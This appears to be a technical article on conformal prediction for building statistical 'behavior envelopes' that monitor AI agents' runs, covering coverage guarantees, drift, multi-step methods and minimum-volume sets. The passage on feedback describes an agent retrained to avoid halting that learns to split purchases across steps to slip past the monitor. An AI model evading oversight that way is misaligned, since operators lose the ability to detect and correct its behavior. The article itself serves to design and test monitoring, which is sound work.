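# Distribution-free envelopes for agent behavior under dependence, drift and feedback

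## What a behavior envelope is and what coverage means

A behavior envelope is a set of possible runs of an agent, computed from its past runs, that should contain the next run with a stated probability. A run, or trajectory, is the record of one episode of the agent's behavior from start to stop. The agent can be a delivery robot, a car, or a program that buys services and edits files. An operator can use the envelope to plan for what the agent will probably do, and can treat a run that leaves the envelope as a reason to investigate.

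Many classical methods for building such a set assume a model of the data, for instance that spending follows a bell curve, and they are wrong to the extent that the model is. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, needs no such model. It works with any predictor. A poor predictor makes the envelope large, but the envelope still contains the next run as often as it should. This guarantee holds for a finite number of past runs, not only in the limit of infinitely many. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the theory as a textbook. The method requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Agents often violate that condition because they and their surroundings change.

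### Predicted and prescribed envelopes

"Envelope" can also mean a limit that somebody sets. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioral envelope" for the bounds that company policies, regulations and technical standards place on a whole sequence of an agent's actions. In one example, an agent that allocates capacity in a 5G phone network lowers the priority of the public-safety service a little at a time. Each reallocation passes its own check, but together they make the network miss the recovery time that the standard requires.

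Both kinds of envelope apply to the sequence as a whole, but a rule fixes the prescribed envelope, while the predicted one describes what the agent usually does. A run can therefore fall inside either one and outside the other. If an agent has routinely edited a configuration file that company policy puts off limits, a predicted envelope will include runs that edit the file. A run that finishes its task in an unusually efficient way may fall outside the predicted envelope and break no rule. Lotfi and colleagues raise a related objection, that monitors that learn from recorded runs are not tied to the governing policy and so cannot recognize a prohibited sequence that has never occurred before. A predicted envelope may well exclude such a sequence, but only because it is unusual.

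The two kinds are still useful together. If every run in the predicted envelope obeys a rule, the next run obeys it with at least the envelope's coverage probability.

### Runs and scores

Suppose a software agent maintains a company's code. Each run has 20 steps, and a log records the money spent and the number of files changed at each step, so each run yields 40 numbers. The operator has logs of 199 runs for calibration and accepts that one run in ten may leave the envelope. This permitted frequency is the miscoverage level α, here 0.10.

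To rank runs by how unusual they are, the operator has to reduce the 40 numbers to one. A score, or nonconformity score, measures how far a run departs from the prediction, and is larger for more unusual runs. From an older batch of runs, separate from the 199, the operator can work out the typical spending and number of files at each step, and the usual spread around each. The score of a run is then its largest departure from these typical values, divided by the usual spread, over all 20 steps and both quantities. A score of 3 means that the run's largest departure was three times the usual spread.

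Other scores would give the same coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because it determines the shape and size of the resulting set. For example, a score that counted only total spending would limit spending but not files.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the version that practitioners use most, keeps the runs that shape the score apart from the runs that set the threshold. It has four steps:

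1. Use one batch of past runs to fit the predictor and fix the score.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration runs, which played no part in step 1.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Let the envelope be the set of all runs whose score is at most q.

In the example, (n+1)(1−α) is 200 × 0.90 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest of the 199 scores. Suppose it equals 2.4. If the typical spending at step 7 is $1.50 with a spread of $0.50, the envelope allows $0.30 to $2.70 at that step. If the agent typically changes 3 files there, with a spread of 2, the envelope allows up to 7. The other 19 steps have similar limits, and a run lies in the envelope only if it stays within the limits at all 20 steps.

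The proof that this works assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is as probable as the original. This is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose the company tosses a coin before the first run to choose between two versions of the agent, and uses the chosen version for every run. The runs are not independent, because they share a version, but they are still exchangeable.

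Suppose the new run's score and the 199 calibration scores are all different. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among them. If its rank is 180 or lower, at most 179 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 180th smallest calibration score and the run is inside the envelope. If its rank is 181 or higher, at least 180 calibration scores lie below it, and the run is outside. The probability of landing inside is therefore exactly 180/200, or 0.90. For general n and α it is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). The argument uses only ranks, so it holds regardless of the distribution of the scores or the quality of the predictor. Ties, which can occur when a log counts whole files, can only raise the coverage, and breaking them at random restores the exact value.

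The "+1" matters when runs are few. With 10 calibration runs and α = 0.1, nine tenths of the scores fall at or below the 9th smallest, but using that score as the threshold would give a coverage of 9/11, about 82%. The rule above selects the 10th smallest, which gives 10/11, about 91%. With fewer than 9 runs, the required rank is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the envelope contains every possible run. At α = 0.01, this happens with fewer than 99 runs.

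An operator can also easily lose the guarantee by accident. Suppose the operator fits two predictors and keeps the one with the smaller errors on the calibration runs. The choice of score then depends on those runs but not on the new run, so the 200 scores are no longer exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise. The operator can avoid the problem by comparing the predictors on the older batch.

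### Four kinds of coverage

"90% coverage" can mean several things, and an envelope that has one kind may lack the others.

| Kind of coverage | What has to hold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | One given step stays inside its limits with probability at least 1−α | Step 7 of the next run stays inside with probability 0.90 |
| Whole-run | Every step of one run stays inside with probability at least 1−α | All 20 steps of the next run stay inside with probability 0.90 |
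| Calibration-conditional | The calibration runs actually in hand give coverage of at least 1−α on future runs | The threshold from these 199 runs holds for at least 90% of future runs |
| Long-run | Over a sequence of predictions, the fraction that contain the outcome comes close to 1−α | Of the next 1,000 runs, about 900 stay inside the envelopes issued for them |

Per-step coverage is much weaker than whole-run coverage. If each of the 20 steps stays inside the envelope with probability 0.90, and the steps are independent, the whole run stays inside with probability 0.90²⁰, or about 0.12. If the steps are dependent, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, reaching 0.90 when the same runs miss at every step. Scoring each run by its largest departure gives whole-run coverage directly. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), which studies robots that move among other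 robots, likewise uses the largest prediction error over a whole trajectory.

Calibration-conditional coverage addresses a limitation of the rank argument, whose 0.90 is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. An operator usually calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months. Once the 199 calibration runs are fixed, the coverage on future runs is fixed too, but the operator does not know whether it is perhaps 0.88 or 0.92.

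If the runs are independent and come from one distribution, and the scores have no ties, the threshold's coverage has an exact distribution. A score's true percentile is the share of all future runs that score no higher, so the threshold's coverage is its own percentile. The percentiles of the 199 calibration scores behave like independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 180th smallest score, so its coverage is the 180th smallest of these numbers, which follows the Beta(180, 20) distribution. In general, the distribution is Beta(k, n+1−k), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is the threshold's rank. The mean in the example is 180/200 = 0.90. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, as here, the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), which gives 0.09/201 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

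Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects this result with classical tolerance regions, which are sets meant to contain a stated share of a population. Statisticians had known the same Beta distribution for these regions since the 1940s.

Under this distribution, about 47% of calibration sets of this size give a coverage below 0.90, but fewer than 2% give one below 0.85. Four times as many calibration runs would halve the standard deviation. An operator who wants 0.90 to be a minimum rather than an average can use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. With the 187th smallest score instead of the 180th, about 97% of calibration sets give a coverage of at least 0.90. The envelope is then larger, and its average coverage is 0.935.

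Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this stronger kind of coverage needs more than exchangeability, because the sorted calibration scores have to settle near the true percentiles, and exchangeable scores need not do so.

Long-run coverage describes the average over many predictions, not any single one. An online rule that widens the envelope after a miss and narrows it after a hit can achieve this coverage for any sequence of runs, which makes it attractive when no other guarantee holds. But it is a weak requirement on its own. A rule that repeatedly issues the set of all possible runs nine times and then the empty set once has exactly 90% long-run coverage, yet its envelopes give no information about the agent's behavior.

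None of the four kinds guarantees a coverage level for a particular type of task. For example, if eight in nine tasks are routine and the envelope covers 95% of the runs on those tasks but only half of the runs on the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. Without further assumptions, no method can rule out such gaps for every type of task.

### How records of an agent stop being exchangeable

The first cause is dependence, which is nearly universal among steps within a run. An agent that has just changed ten files will probably run tests next, and expensive steps tend to cluster. The 3,980 steps in the 199 runs should therefore not be treated as exchangeable observations. Using whole runs as the units solves this problem if the runs themselves are exchangeable. They may not be if the agent keeps a memory between runs or if consecutive runs work through one large job, because the next run then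 resembles recent runs more than early ones.

The loss of coverage depends on how far the dependence reaches. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated a series in which each error is a sum of the most recent random shocks, so only nearby errors share shocks. They gave the method the true prediction function, aimed for 90% coverage and averaged over a million trials per setting. Coverage was on target when errors shared no shocks. When they shared any, coverage fell short by an amount that looked proportional to t/n, where t is the reach of the dependence and n is the number of calibration points. Short-range dependence is therefore a mild problem in a long record, provided the distribution doesn't change.

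Drift, a change over time in the distribution of runs, is a harder problem. It can occur when a supplier raises its prices, the company moves to a new kind of project, or a developer updates the model inside the agent. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, simulated 2,000 observations in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed gradually throughout. Conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 83.8% of the outcomes on average, and coverage fell further as the drift continued. Average coverage was 83.5% with two abrupt changes instead, and 90.0% with no change. Adding older data does not solve the problem, because that data reflects conditions further from the current ones. Barber and colleagues note that coverage tends to fall below the target when outcomes become more variable over time and to exceed it when they become less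 variable, in which case an operator's envelope may be larger than necessary.

Feedback is drift caused by the agent or by the envelope itself. A maintenance agent that spends a month merging duplicate files changes how many files its later tasks touch. A subtler kind of feedback arises when somebody acts on the envelope. Binny and Dixit study a robot that plans its path around predictions of where others will go. The calibration data come from a controller with no safety margin, and conformal prediction turns the prediction errors in those data into a margin. The robot then keeps a greater distance, and the others, who plan around the robot, move differently in response. The margin was calibrated on how they moved before, so it may no longer be the right size. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift. The same problem arises for a software agent if the operator starts to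 halt runs that leave the envelope and then retrains the agent to avoid being halted. The agent may learn to split one large purchase over several steps, and the old logs contain no such runs.

### Why arbitrary data defeat a one-shot guarantee

Exchangeability fails easily. Some methods guarantee 90% coverage of the next run without any assumptions, but their predicted sets are too large to be useful. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) shows that when the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and the data are fully arbitrary, a set with guaranteed coverage 1−α must on average cover at least a share 1−α of the interval.

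If runs can be arbitrary, the same past runs could be followed by any run y. The envelope depends only on the past runs, so it is the same whichever y comes next. To guarantee 90% coverage, it must therefore contain each possible run with probability at least 0.90, including one that spends the entire budget at the first step. When a run is described by a number between 0 and 1, averaging this probability over all the values shows that the envelope's expected length is at least 0.90. A method that ignores the data and returns a random nine tenths of the interval achieves this minimum.

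A usable one-shot guarantee therefore needs an assumption that relates past runs to the next one. Exchangeability is one such assumption, and we can ask how much coverage remains when it holds only approximately.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In symbols, d(P, Q) is the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It is 0 when the distributions agree and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

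Suppose the calibration runs are independent draws from P, while the next run comes, independently of them, from Q. Fix the calibration runs for a moment. The envelope is then one particular set of runs, and "the next run lies in the envelope" is an event. By the definition of the distance, its probability under Q is at most d(P, Q) below its probability under P. This is true for every possible set of calibration runs, so it remains true on average over them, and under P that average is at least 1−α. Hence

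coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

If one task in twenty is now of a kind the agent never met during calibration, and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.05. The envelope in the example then still has coverage of at least 0.85, no matter how the agent behaves on the new tasks.

The bound can't be improved without more knowledge of the change. Coverage falls by the full distance if a change moves 5% of the probability from runs inside the envelope to runs outside it, but stays the same if the probability moves only among runs inside. The bound needs only the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of runs. For example, if an agent begins to spend a little earlier in each run but strays no further than before at its worst step, its distribution of runs changes more than its distribution of scores.

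The distance is subtracted from the guaranteed coverage, so it matters more when α is small. A distance of 0.04 can raise the miscoverage from 10% to 14%, which many operators could accept, but it can also raise it from 1% to 5%, five times the permitted rate. The operator cannot compute the distance from the calibration runs, because there is no data from Q yet. Anyone who puts a number on it is making an assumption and has to defend it with knowledge of what changed.

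When the runs depend on one another, a similar bound applies to the record as a whole. If the joint distribution of all n+1 runs is within distance d of some exchangeable distribution, coverage falls by at most d. Barber and colleagues show that this bound can be far too pessimistic. In their example, the probability of a yes-or-no outcome being yes alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε from one observation to the next. In a long record the alternation is easy to detect, so the joint distribution is at a distance near 1 from every exchangeable distribution, and the bound guarantees almost no coverage. Yet the true loss of coverage is at most 4ε, or four percentage points when ε is 0.01. They obtain this figure by swapping the new observation with one old observation at a time and measuring how much each swap changes the joint distribution.

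## Covering a whole run instead of each step

Dependence between the steps of a run need not reduce coverage if the operator calibrates on complete runs. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) assumes only that the recorded runs and the new one are exchangeable. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. For example, expensive steps may cluster, or a mistake at step 3 may spoil everything after it. A score turns each run into one number, and exchangeable runs have exchangeable scores, which is enough for the rank argument to hold.

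Covering whole runs shrinks the sample because each run counts as one observation, so an operator with one very long log has only one. *JANET* (2024), a method for forecasting several steps at once, has an exact guarantee when there are many independent series, but only an approximate one for a single series.

Limits that each hold at one step with probability 0.90 are too tight for a whole run, because every step adds a chance to miss. With 20 independent steps, an operator who investigates every run that leaves the limits would investigate 88% of ordinary runs. For 90% of ordinary runs to stay within the limits at every step, each step would need about 99.5% coverage.

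### Splitting α across the steps

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted miscoverage among the steps. With α = 0.10 and 20 steps, each step gets 0.005. The probability that at least one step misses is at most the sum of the 20 probabilities, which is 0.10. This bound holds under any dependence between the steps.

In the example, each step has its own threshold and its own score, which is the larger of the two scaled departures (spending and files). A threshold at level 0.005 is finite only if there are at least 199 calibration runs. With exactly 199, the threshold at each step is the 199th smallest score, which is the largest, so a single extreme run can widen the envelope.

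Bonferroni is more conservative when the same runs tend to miss at many steps. If the steps are independent, whole-run coverage is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.905, which is close to the 0.90 target. If the same runs miss at every step, coverage is 0.995, and the envelope is much larger than the target requires. Agents tend toward the second case, because a run that goes wrong usually goes wrong for several steps.

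*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses this correction to steer robots among pedestrians. A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's position, and conformal prediction gives a radius around each forecast. The robot plans a path that keeps the required safety distance plus this radius from every forecast position. If a pedestrian is within the radius of the forecast, the robot is at least the safety distance away from them.

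Their first experiment simulated three pedestrians over 20 steps, with 2,000 runs for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The target was 95% coverage of whole runs, so each step was allowed a miscoverage of 0.0025. The errors of all 20 forecasts made at the start stayed within their radii in 498 of the 500 test runs, or 99.6%. This met the target, but the radii were much larger than 95% coverage requires.

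The second experiment put a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians for 60 steps. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues took this as confirmation of their theorem, but their experiment departed from it in three ways. They divided 0.05 by 30 instead of 60 because calibration runs were scarce, which guarantees only 90% over the full 60 steps. For each forecast horizon, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run. They also let the controller relax its safety margin when it could find no plan that kept to the margin. Because of these changes, the result is evidence only about that intersection and doesn't test the theorem.

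### One score for the whole run

Bonferroni is wasteful because it calibrates 20 thresholds and then assumes the worst about how their misses combine. A single score for the whole run avoids this. Let e₁, …, e_T be the prediction errors at the T steps, and choose a positive scaling factor w_t for each step. The score is the largest scaled error,

s = max(w₁e₁, …, w_Te_T).

If q is the conformal threshold for this score, the envelope contains the runs in which every error e_t is at most q/w_t. Coverage of the whole run is a single event, so the miss probabilities of separate steps don't have to be added. At α = 0.10, the threshold needs only 9 calibration runs to be finite, regardless of run length. Nine runs are too few to rely on, however, because about 13% of calibration sets of that size give a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of future runs. With the 199 runs of the example, the threshold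 is the 180th smallest score, whereas covering each step separately uses the largest error at each step.

The guarantee holds for any factors that the operator fixes without looking at the calibration runs, but the factors determine where the envelope is loose and where it is tight. Suppose a run has two steps. The absolute error of the spending forecast is uniformly distributed from $0 to $1 at step 1 and from $0 to $10 at step 2, and the two errors are independent. If there are enough calibration runs to set the threshold exactly, each choice of factors below covers 90% of runs.

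| How the operator sets the factors | Largest error allowed at step 1 | Largest error allowed at step 2 | Runs that miss at step 1 | Runs that miss at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal factors | $9.00 | $9.00 | 0% | 10% |
| In inverse proportion to each step's range | $0.95 | $9.49 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| To make the sum of the two limits smallest | $1.00 | $9.00 | 0% | 10% |
| To make the threshold smallest, with factors that sum to 1 | $0.90 | $10.00 | 10% | 0% |

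Equal factors give step 1 a limit nine times larger than any error that can occur there. This problem is common because forecasts usually get worse further ahead, so the last steps set the threshold for all the others. Dividing each error by its step's usual spread, as in the maintenance example, removes most of the excess and distributes the misses evenly across steps.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, learn the factors from data, using the criterion in the last row. They split the calibration runs in two, and use one part to search for the factors that make the threshold smallest and the other to compute the threshold for the envelope. Without the split, the scores would not be exchangeable. The factors must sum to 1, because otherwise the search could shrink the threshold to zero by shrinking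 all the factors.

Minimizing q favors tightening the limits that are already tight, as the table shows. This is because each limit is q/w_t and the factors sum to 1, so q equals 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the limits. In the two-step example, the limit is five cents tighter at step 1 than with scaling by range, but 51 cents looser at step 2. That suits a robot that must avoid whatever it could hit soonest. An operator who worries about large purchases late in a run should choose the factors differently, for instance according to how much harm an error of a given size does at each step.

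Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with Bonferroni at a 95% target, over 100 random splits of the data. For simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with 50 runs used to set the factors and 596 to set the threshold, their method covered 95.6% of whole runs on average, and Bonferroni covered 99.5%. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Their method gave smaller regions in both cases, with a greater reduction for the pedestrians. They attribute this to rare large errors in the pedestrian data. Bonferroni uses the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each of the 20 steps, and a long tail makes that percentile large.

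On the F-16 data, using 400 of the 1,000 calibration runs for the factors instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but made coverage vary more between splits, raising its standard deviation from 0.0077 to 0.0095.

The scaling can also come from a forecaster that generates whole sample paths. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes a band that takes its center and spread at each step from such paths, and its width from their largest scaled deviations. The band is only as reliable as the forecaster, so a formal guarantee still requires calibration on held-out data. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) average the squared scaled errors instead of taking the largest error, so a large error at one step is acceptable if the others are small. Their guarantee is approximate and applies to a single stationary series.

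### Copula methods

A copula describes how the percentiles of several quantities occur together, separately from the distribution of each quantity. It would show, for example, whether runs that are extreme at step 7 tend to be extreme at step 8 too. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use this information to set looser per-step levels than Bonferroni would. They use one set of calibration runs to convert the error at each step into a percentile. On a second set, they look for one percentile limit per step such that enough runs stay below all the limits at once, and choose the limits with the smallest sum. Bonferroni corresponds to the lowest joint coverage that any copula allows, which for 20 limits at 0.995 is 1 − 20 × 0.005 = 0.90.

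The copula method produced much smaller regions than Bonferroni. On recorded vehicle paths, 30 steps ahead with a 90% target, Bonferroni covered 98.8% of the runs with an average area of 396.9, while the copula method covered 90.2% with an average area of 126.8.

Sun and Yu state that their method guarantees whole-run coverage in finite samples, but the proof has a gap. Suppose the second set has 9 runs and α = 0.10. All 9 runs then have to lie within the limits, so the lowest possible limit at each step is the largest percentile among the 9. A new run exceeds this maximum with probability 1/10 at any one step. If the steps are independent, and the first set is large enough to give accurate percentiles, the new run stays within all the limits over n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ. For 20 steps this is 12%, well below the 90% that the method is supposed to guarantee. The proof relies on ranking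 the lists of percentiles like single numbers, which isn't possible because one run can be higher than another at step 3 and lower at step 8.

The shortfall shrinks as the second set grows relative to the number of steps, which is why coverage in Sun and Yu's larger experiments was at or just above 90%. In the smallest, which used 100 calibration series, half of them in the second set, to forecast 50 days of COVID-19 cases, coverage fell below the target in one of three trials. Bonferroni has no finite threshold there either, since it needs 499 series for 50 steps. Zhou and colleagues later tested the copula method on synthetic runs with a 90% target, and its coverage was 89.6% when 10% of the runs were erratic, 88.5% at 20% and 87.8% at 50%.

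An operator can keep the copula's limits and recover the guarantee by using the limits as scaling factors. The operator divides the error at each step by the copula's limit for that step, takes the largest ratio as the run's score, and uses a third set of runs to set the threshold for that score.

### Bands that adapt to how erratic a run is

Fixed scaling factors can vary from step to step but are the same for every run. Zhou and colleagues give the example of pedestrians at night, nine in ten of whom are sober and the rest drunk. An envelope can reach 90% coverage by containing every sober pedestrian's path and no drunk pedestrian's, although a car most needs to predict the drunk ones.

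Their method starts with preliminary limits from adaptive conformal inference, the online rule that widens after a miss and narrows after a hit, here applied from step to step within a run. Because this rule alone controls only the long-run share of missed steps, Zhou and colleagues add a calibration over complete runs:

1. Apply the online rule to every calibration run, one step at a time, as if the run were happening now.
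2. Record the largest amount by which the run leaves its preliminary limits. This is its score, and it is zero if the run never leaves them.
3. Take the usual conformal threshold of these scores.
4. In the new run, extend the preliminary limits by the threshold at every step.

If the preliminary limits at step 7 are $1 and $2 and the agent spends $2.60, it exceeds the upper limit by $0.60. A threshold of $0.80 would give final limits of $0.20 and $2.80. A variant measures the excess as a share of the width of the preliminary limits, so erratic runs, whose limits are already wide, get a larger extension. Either way, the same rule produces every run's score, so the scores are exchangeable and whole-run coverage is at least 1−α. The operator has to use separate runs to choose how strongly the online rule reacts.

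In their pedestrian experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 1,291 simulated paths of 20 steps and added extra noise to 10% of them. They trained and calibrated on 1,000 paths, tested on the other 291, and repeated this 100 times. The comparison method scored each run by its largest scaled error, using the same scaling factors for every run. The widths are on a scale where the data span 2.

| Extra noise in the erratic paths | Method | Average width | All paths covered | Erratic paths covered |
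|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed factors | 0.172 | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| None | Adaptive | 0.201 | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Medium | Fixed factors | 0.247 | 90.0% | 12.5% |
| Medium | Adaptive | 0.232 | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| High | Fixed factors | 0.341 | 90.0% | 9.2% |
| High | Adaptive | 0.257 | 90.1% | 36.4% |

An adaptive band helps only when runs differ. With no extra noise, it was 17% wider than the fixed band and brought almost no benefit. With medium noise, it was slightly narrower than the fixed band and contained four times as many of the erratic paths, but half of the erratic paths still left it.

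The adaptive band works better on longer runs, because the online rule needs some steps to estimate how erratic a run is. On synthetic runs of 5 steps, it covered 13.6% of the erratic ones, compared with 6.7% for the fixed band. On runs of 100 steps, it covered 65.6%, compared with 6.0%, and was about half as wide as the fixed band. The adaptive band also lost less coverage when the mix of runs changed. When 10% of the calibration runs and 50% of the test runs were erratic, it covered 79.5% of all test runs, compared with 53.0% for the fixed band. Neither band has a coverage guarantee in that case.

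Zhou and colleagues also report Bonferroni bands that span the whole range of the data in both experiments. This comparison is probably too harsh on Bonferroni. In the synthetic experiment the bands were that wide even with 2,500 calibration runs, although a finite threshold for 100 steps at α = 0.10 requires only 999 runs.

When used for monitoring, adaptive limits can miss gradual changes. If an agent slowly becomes more erratic during a run, the limits widen too, so a run that should raise an alarm may stay inside them. An operator who wants to detect such a change should use fixed limits, either alone or alongside adaptive ones.

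### Forecasts renewed at every step

An envelope's limits can all be computed before the run starts, or each step's limits can be computed after the earlier steps have been observed. Limits computed step by step are usually tighter, because a forecast one step ahead is more accurate than one 20 steps ahead. They still define a set of runs, which contains every run whose steps all stay within the limits computed from that run's earlier steps. But the limits for step 15 are not known at the start, which matters if the operator needs to reserve a budget.

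Lindemann and colleagues proved the Bonferroni guarantee for both kinds. At every step, their robot makes new forecasts and a new plan, then carries out only the plan's first action, so its safety depends only on the 20 one-step forecasts. Over the 500 test runs, renewing the forecasts lowered the average penalty on the robot's path, which rises with the robot's speed, from 414 to 367.1. The theorem assumes that the robot can find a safe plan at every step and that the pedestrians do not react to the robot. Binny and Dixit drop the second assumption.

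Some planners use every forecast they make during a run, near and distant. A 20-step run has 20 forecasts at the start, 19 after the first step, and so on, for a total of 210. To cover them all with probability 0.90, Bonferroni needs at least 2,099 calibration runs. Using the largest scaled error among the 210 as the score still requires only 9. Zhou and colleagues extend their adaptive bands in this way. On synthetic runs of 100 steps, the average width rose from 0.163 for forecasts one step ahead to 0.208 for up to three steps and 0.233 for up to five, while whole-run coverage stayed close to 90%.

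The operator has to replay the calibration runs under the same conditions. A forecast for step 8 of an old run may use steps 1 to 7 of that run but nothing later, even though the log contains the rest.

### Runs of different lengths and runs that stop early

Many agents decide when a task is finished, so their runs differ in length. A largest-error score needs no change to handle this, because it takes the maximum over the steps that took place. The run is still the unit, so its length may depend on anything else in the run. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) treats a related case, predicting biomarkers over time in patients measured at irregular times. Three of the five forecasting methods in that study missed the target coverage on their own, and all five reached it after conformal calibration.

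Whole-run coverage is an average over short and long runs, and long runs have more chances to leave the envelope. Suppose half the runs have 5 steps and half have 20, and each step independently has the same chance of falling outside the envelope. An envelope with 90% coverage overall contains about 96% of the short runs and 84% of the long ones. If the operator knows before the start which kind of task is coming, a separate threshold for each kind gives 90% coverage for both, as long as each kind has enough calibration runs.

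Extending a short envelope to a longer run is less safe. Sun and Yu do this by moving a window of fixed length along the run and choosing each new limit so that the latest window has the required coverage. This covers each window with the stated probability, but the run contains many windows, so the probability of covering all of them can be lower, as with the 20 steps. They list coverage of the whole horizon as future work.

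A run that ends too soon can also go undetected. If an agent crashes after one ordinary step, its largest error is small and the run lies inside the envelope. To catch this, an operator has to include the run's length in the score, for example as one more quantity with a typical value and a usual spread.

Truncated logs cause the opposite problem. If a time limit or an operator halted a calibration run at step 9, its log lacks any errors from steps 10 to 20, so the recorded score and the threshold may be too low. If new runs will face the same halting rule, the halted run counts as complete and needs no correction. Otherwise, the safe choice is to set its score to infinity, which can only raise the threshold. With 199 calibration runs and α = 0.10, the threshold stays finite with up to 19 such logs, but with 20 it becomes infinite and the envelope contains every possible run.

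The guarantee still holds if the operator halts the new run early. A run that stays inside its limits at all 20 steps is also inside them at each of the first 9, so the operator can check at every step and stop the run the first time it leaves the limits. The probability of stopping an ordinary run by mistake is at most α across all 20 checks combined.

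## Making the envelope as small as possible

An envelope with 90% coverage can still be too large to be useful, and its size depends heavily on its shape. Scoring each run by its largest error always gives a box, which doesn't account for how the quantities vary together. If an agent nearly always spends more when it changes many files, the box still includes runs with many changed files and little spending, which almost never occur. An envelope that excludes those runs is smaller and flags such a run when one does occur.

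### Minimum-volume sets

A minimum-volume set is the smallest set that holds a stated share of the probability, here 1−α. "Volume" means length for one quantity, area for two, and so on. For discrete actions such as tool calls, the set's size is the number of possible records it contains.

If the runs have a known density, the minimum-volume set is a density level set, which contains all runs whose density is at least some level t, with t chosen so that the set's probability is exactly 1−α. If L is this set and G is any other set with probability at least 1−α, then the part of G outside L has at least as much probability as the part of L outside G. Density is below t outside L and at least t inside it, so the part of G outside L must also have at least as much volume as the part of L outside G, which makes G at least as large as L.

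Which envelope is shortest depends on the scale used to measure length. Suppose spending per run follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1. The shortest 90% interval goes from $0 to $2.30 if length is measured in dollars, but from $0.08 to $3.93 if it is measured on a logarithmic scale. An operator should pick the scale on which differences of the same size matter equally.

### An example with two correlated quantities

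Let x and y be an agent's spending and number of changed files at one step, each measured as a departure from its typical value in units of its usual spread. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. Their density depends only on

D = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19,

and falls as D grows, so the level sets are ellipses of the form D ≤ c. For two Gaussian quantities, D exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2). Setting this to 0.10 gives c = 2 ln 10, or about 4.61. The area of the ellipse is πc√0.19, which is about 6.3.

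The Bonferroni correction allows each quantity a miscoverage of 0.05, so the limits are ±1.96 and the box has an area of 3.92², or about 15.4. The box covers about 93% of runs, more than the required 90%. A square that covers exactly 90% still has an area of about 12.9, twice that of the ellipse.

A run with x = 1 and y = −1 lies well inside the box because each departure is ordinary by itself. But D is 20 and the density is about 13,000 times lower than at x = 1, y = 1, so the ellipse excludes the run. The ellipse also includes some runs that the box excludes, such as x = 2.1 and y = 1.9, where both quantities are high together. Xu, Jiang and Xie (2024), in *Conformal prediction for multi-dimensional time series by ellipsoidal sets*, use the same argument against boxes when they build ellipsoids for dependent data.

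### Learning the smallest set from past runs

In practice the operator has runs but doesn't know their density. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, search for a small set without estimating the density first. They assume the n runs are independent draws from one distribution. The operator fixes a class of candidate sets in advance, such as all ellipses, then picks the smallest one that contains at least a share 1−α−φ of the runs.

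The tolerance φ has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate's share of the runs is within φ of its true probability. When that holds, two things follow:

- The chosen set has a true probability of at least 1−α−2φ.
- Its volume is no larger than that of the smallest candidate with a true probability of at least 1−α.

The best candidate has a true probability of at least 1−α, so it contains at least a share 1−α−φ of the runs and is eligible. The chosen set is the smallest eligible one, so it is no larger than the best candidate. It also contains at least a share 1−α−φ of the runs, and its true probability is at most φ below the share it contains, so its true probability is at least 1−α−2φ.

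The tolerance grows with the richness of the class. For a finite class of N sets, it is

φ = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

For an infinite class, Scott and Nowak use the VC dimension V, which is the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. The tolerance is then

φ = √[32(V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n].

The table shows how many runs these formulas require for a coverage loss 2φ of at most two percentage points, with δ = 0.05.

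| Class of candidate sets | VC dimension | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed sets | not used | 53,000 |
| All ellipses in 2 dimensions | 5 | 29 million |
| All ellipsoids in 40 dimensions | 860 | 6.2 billion |

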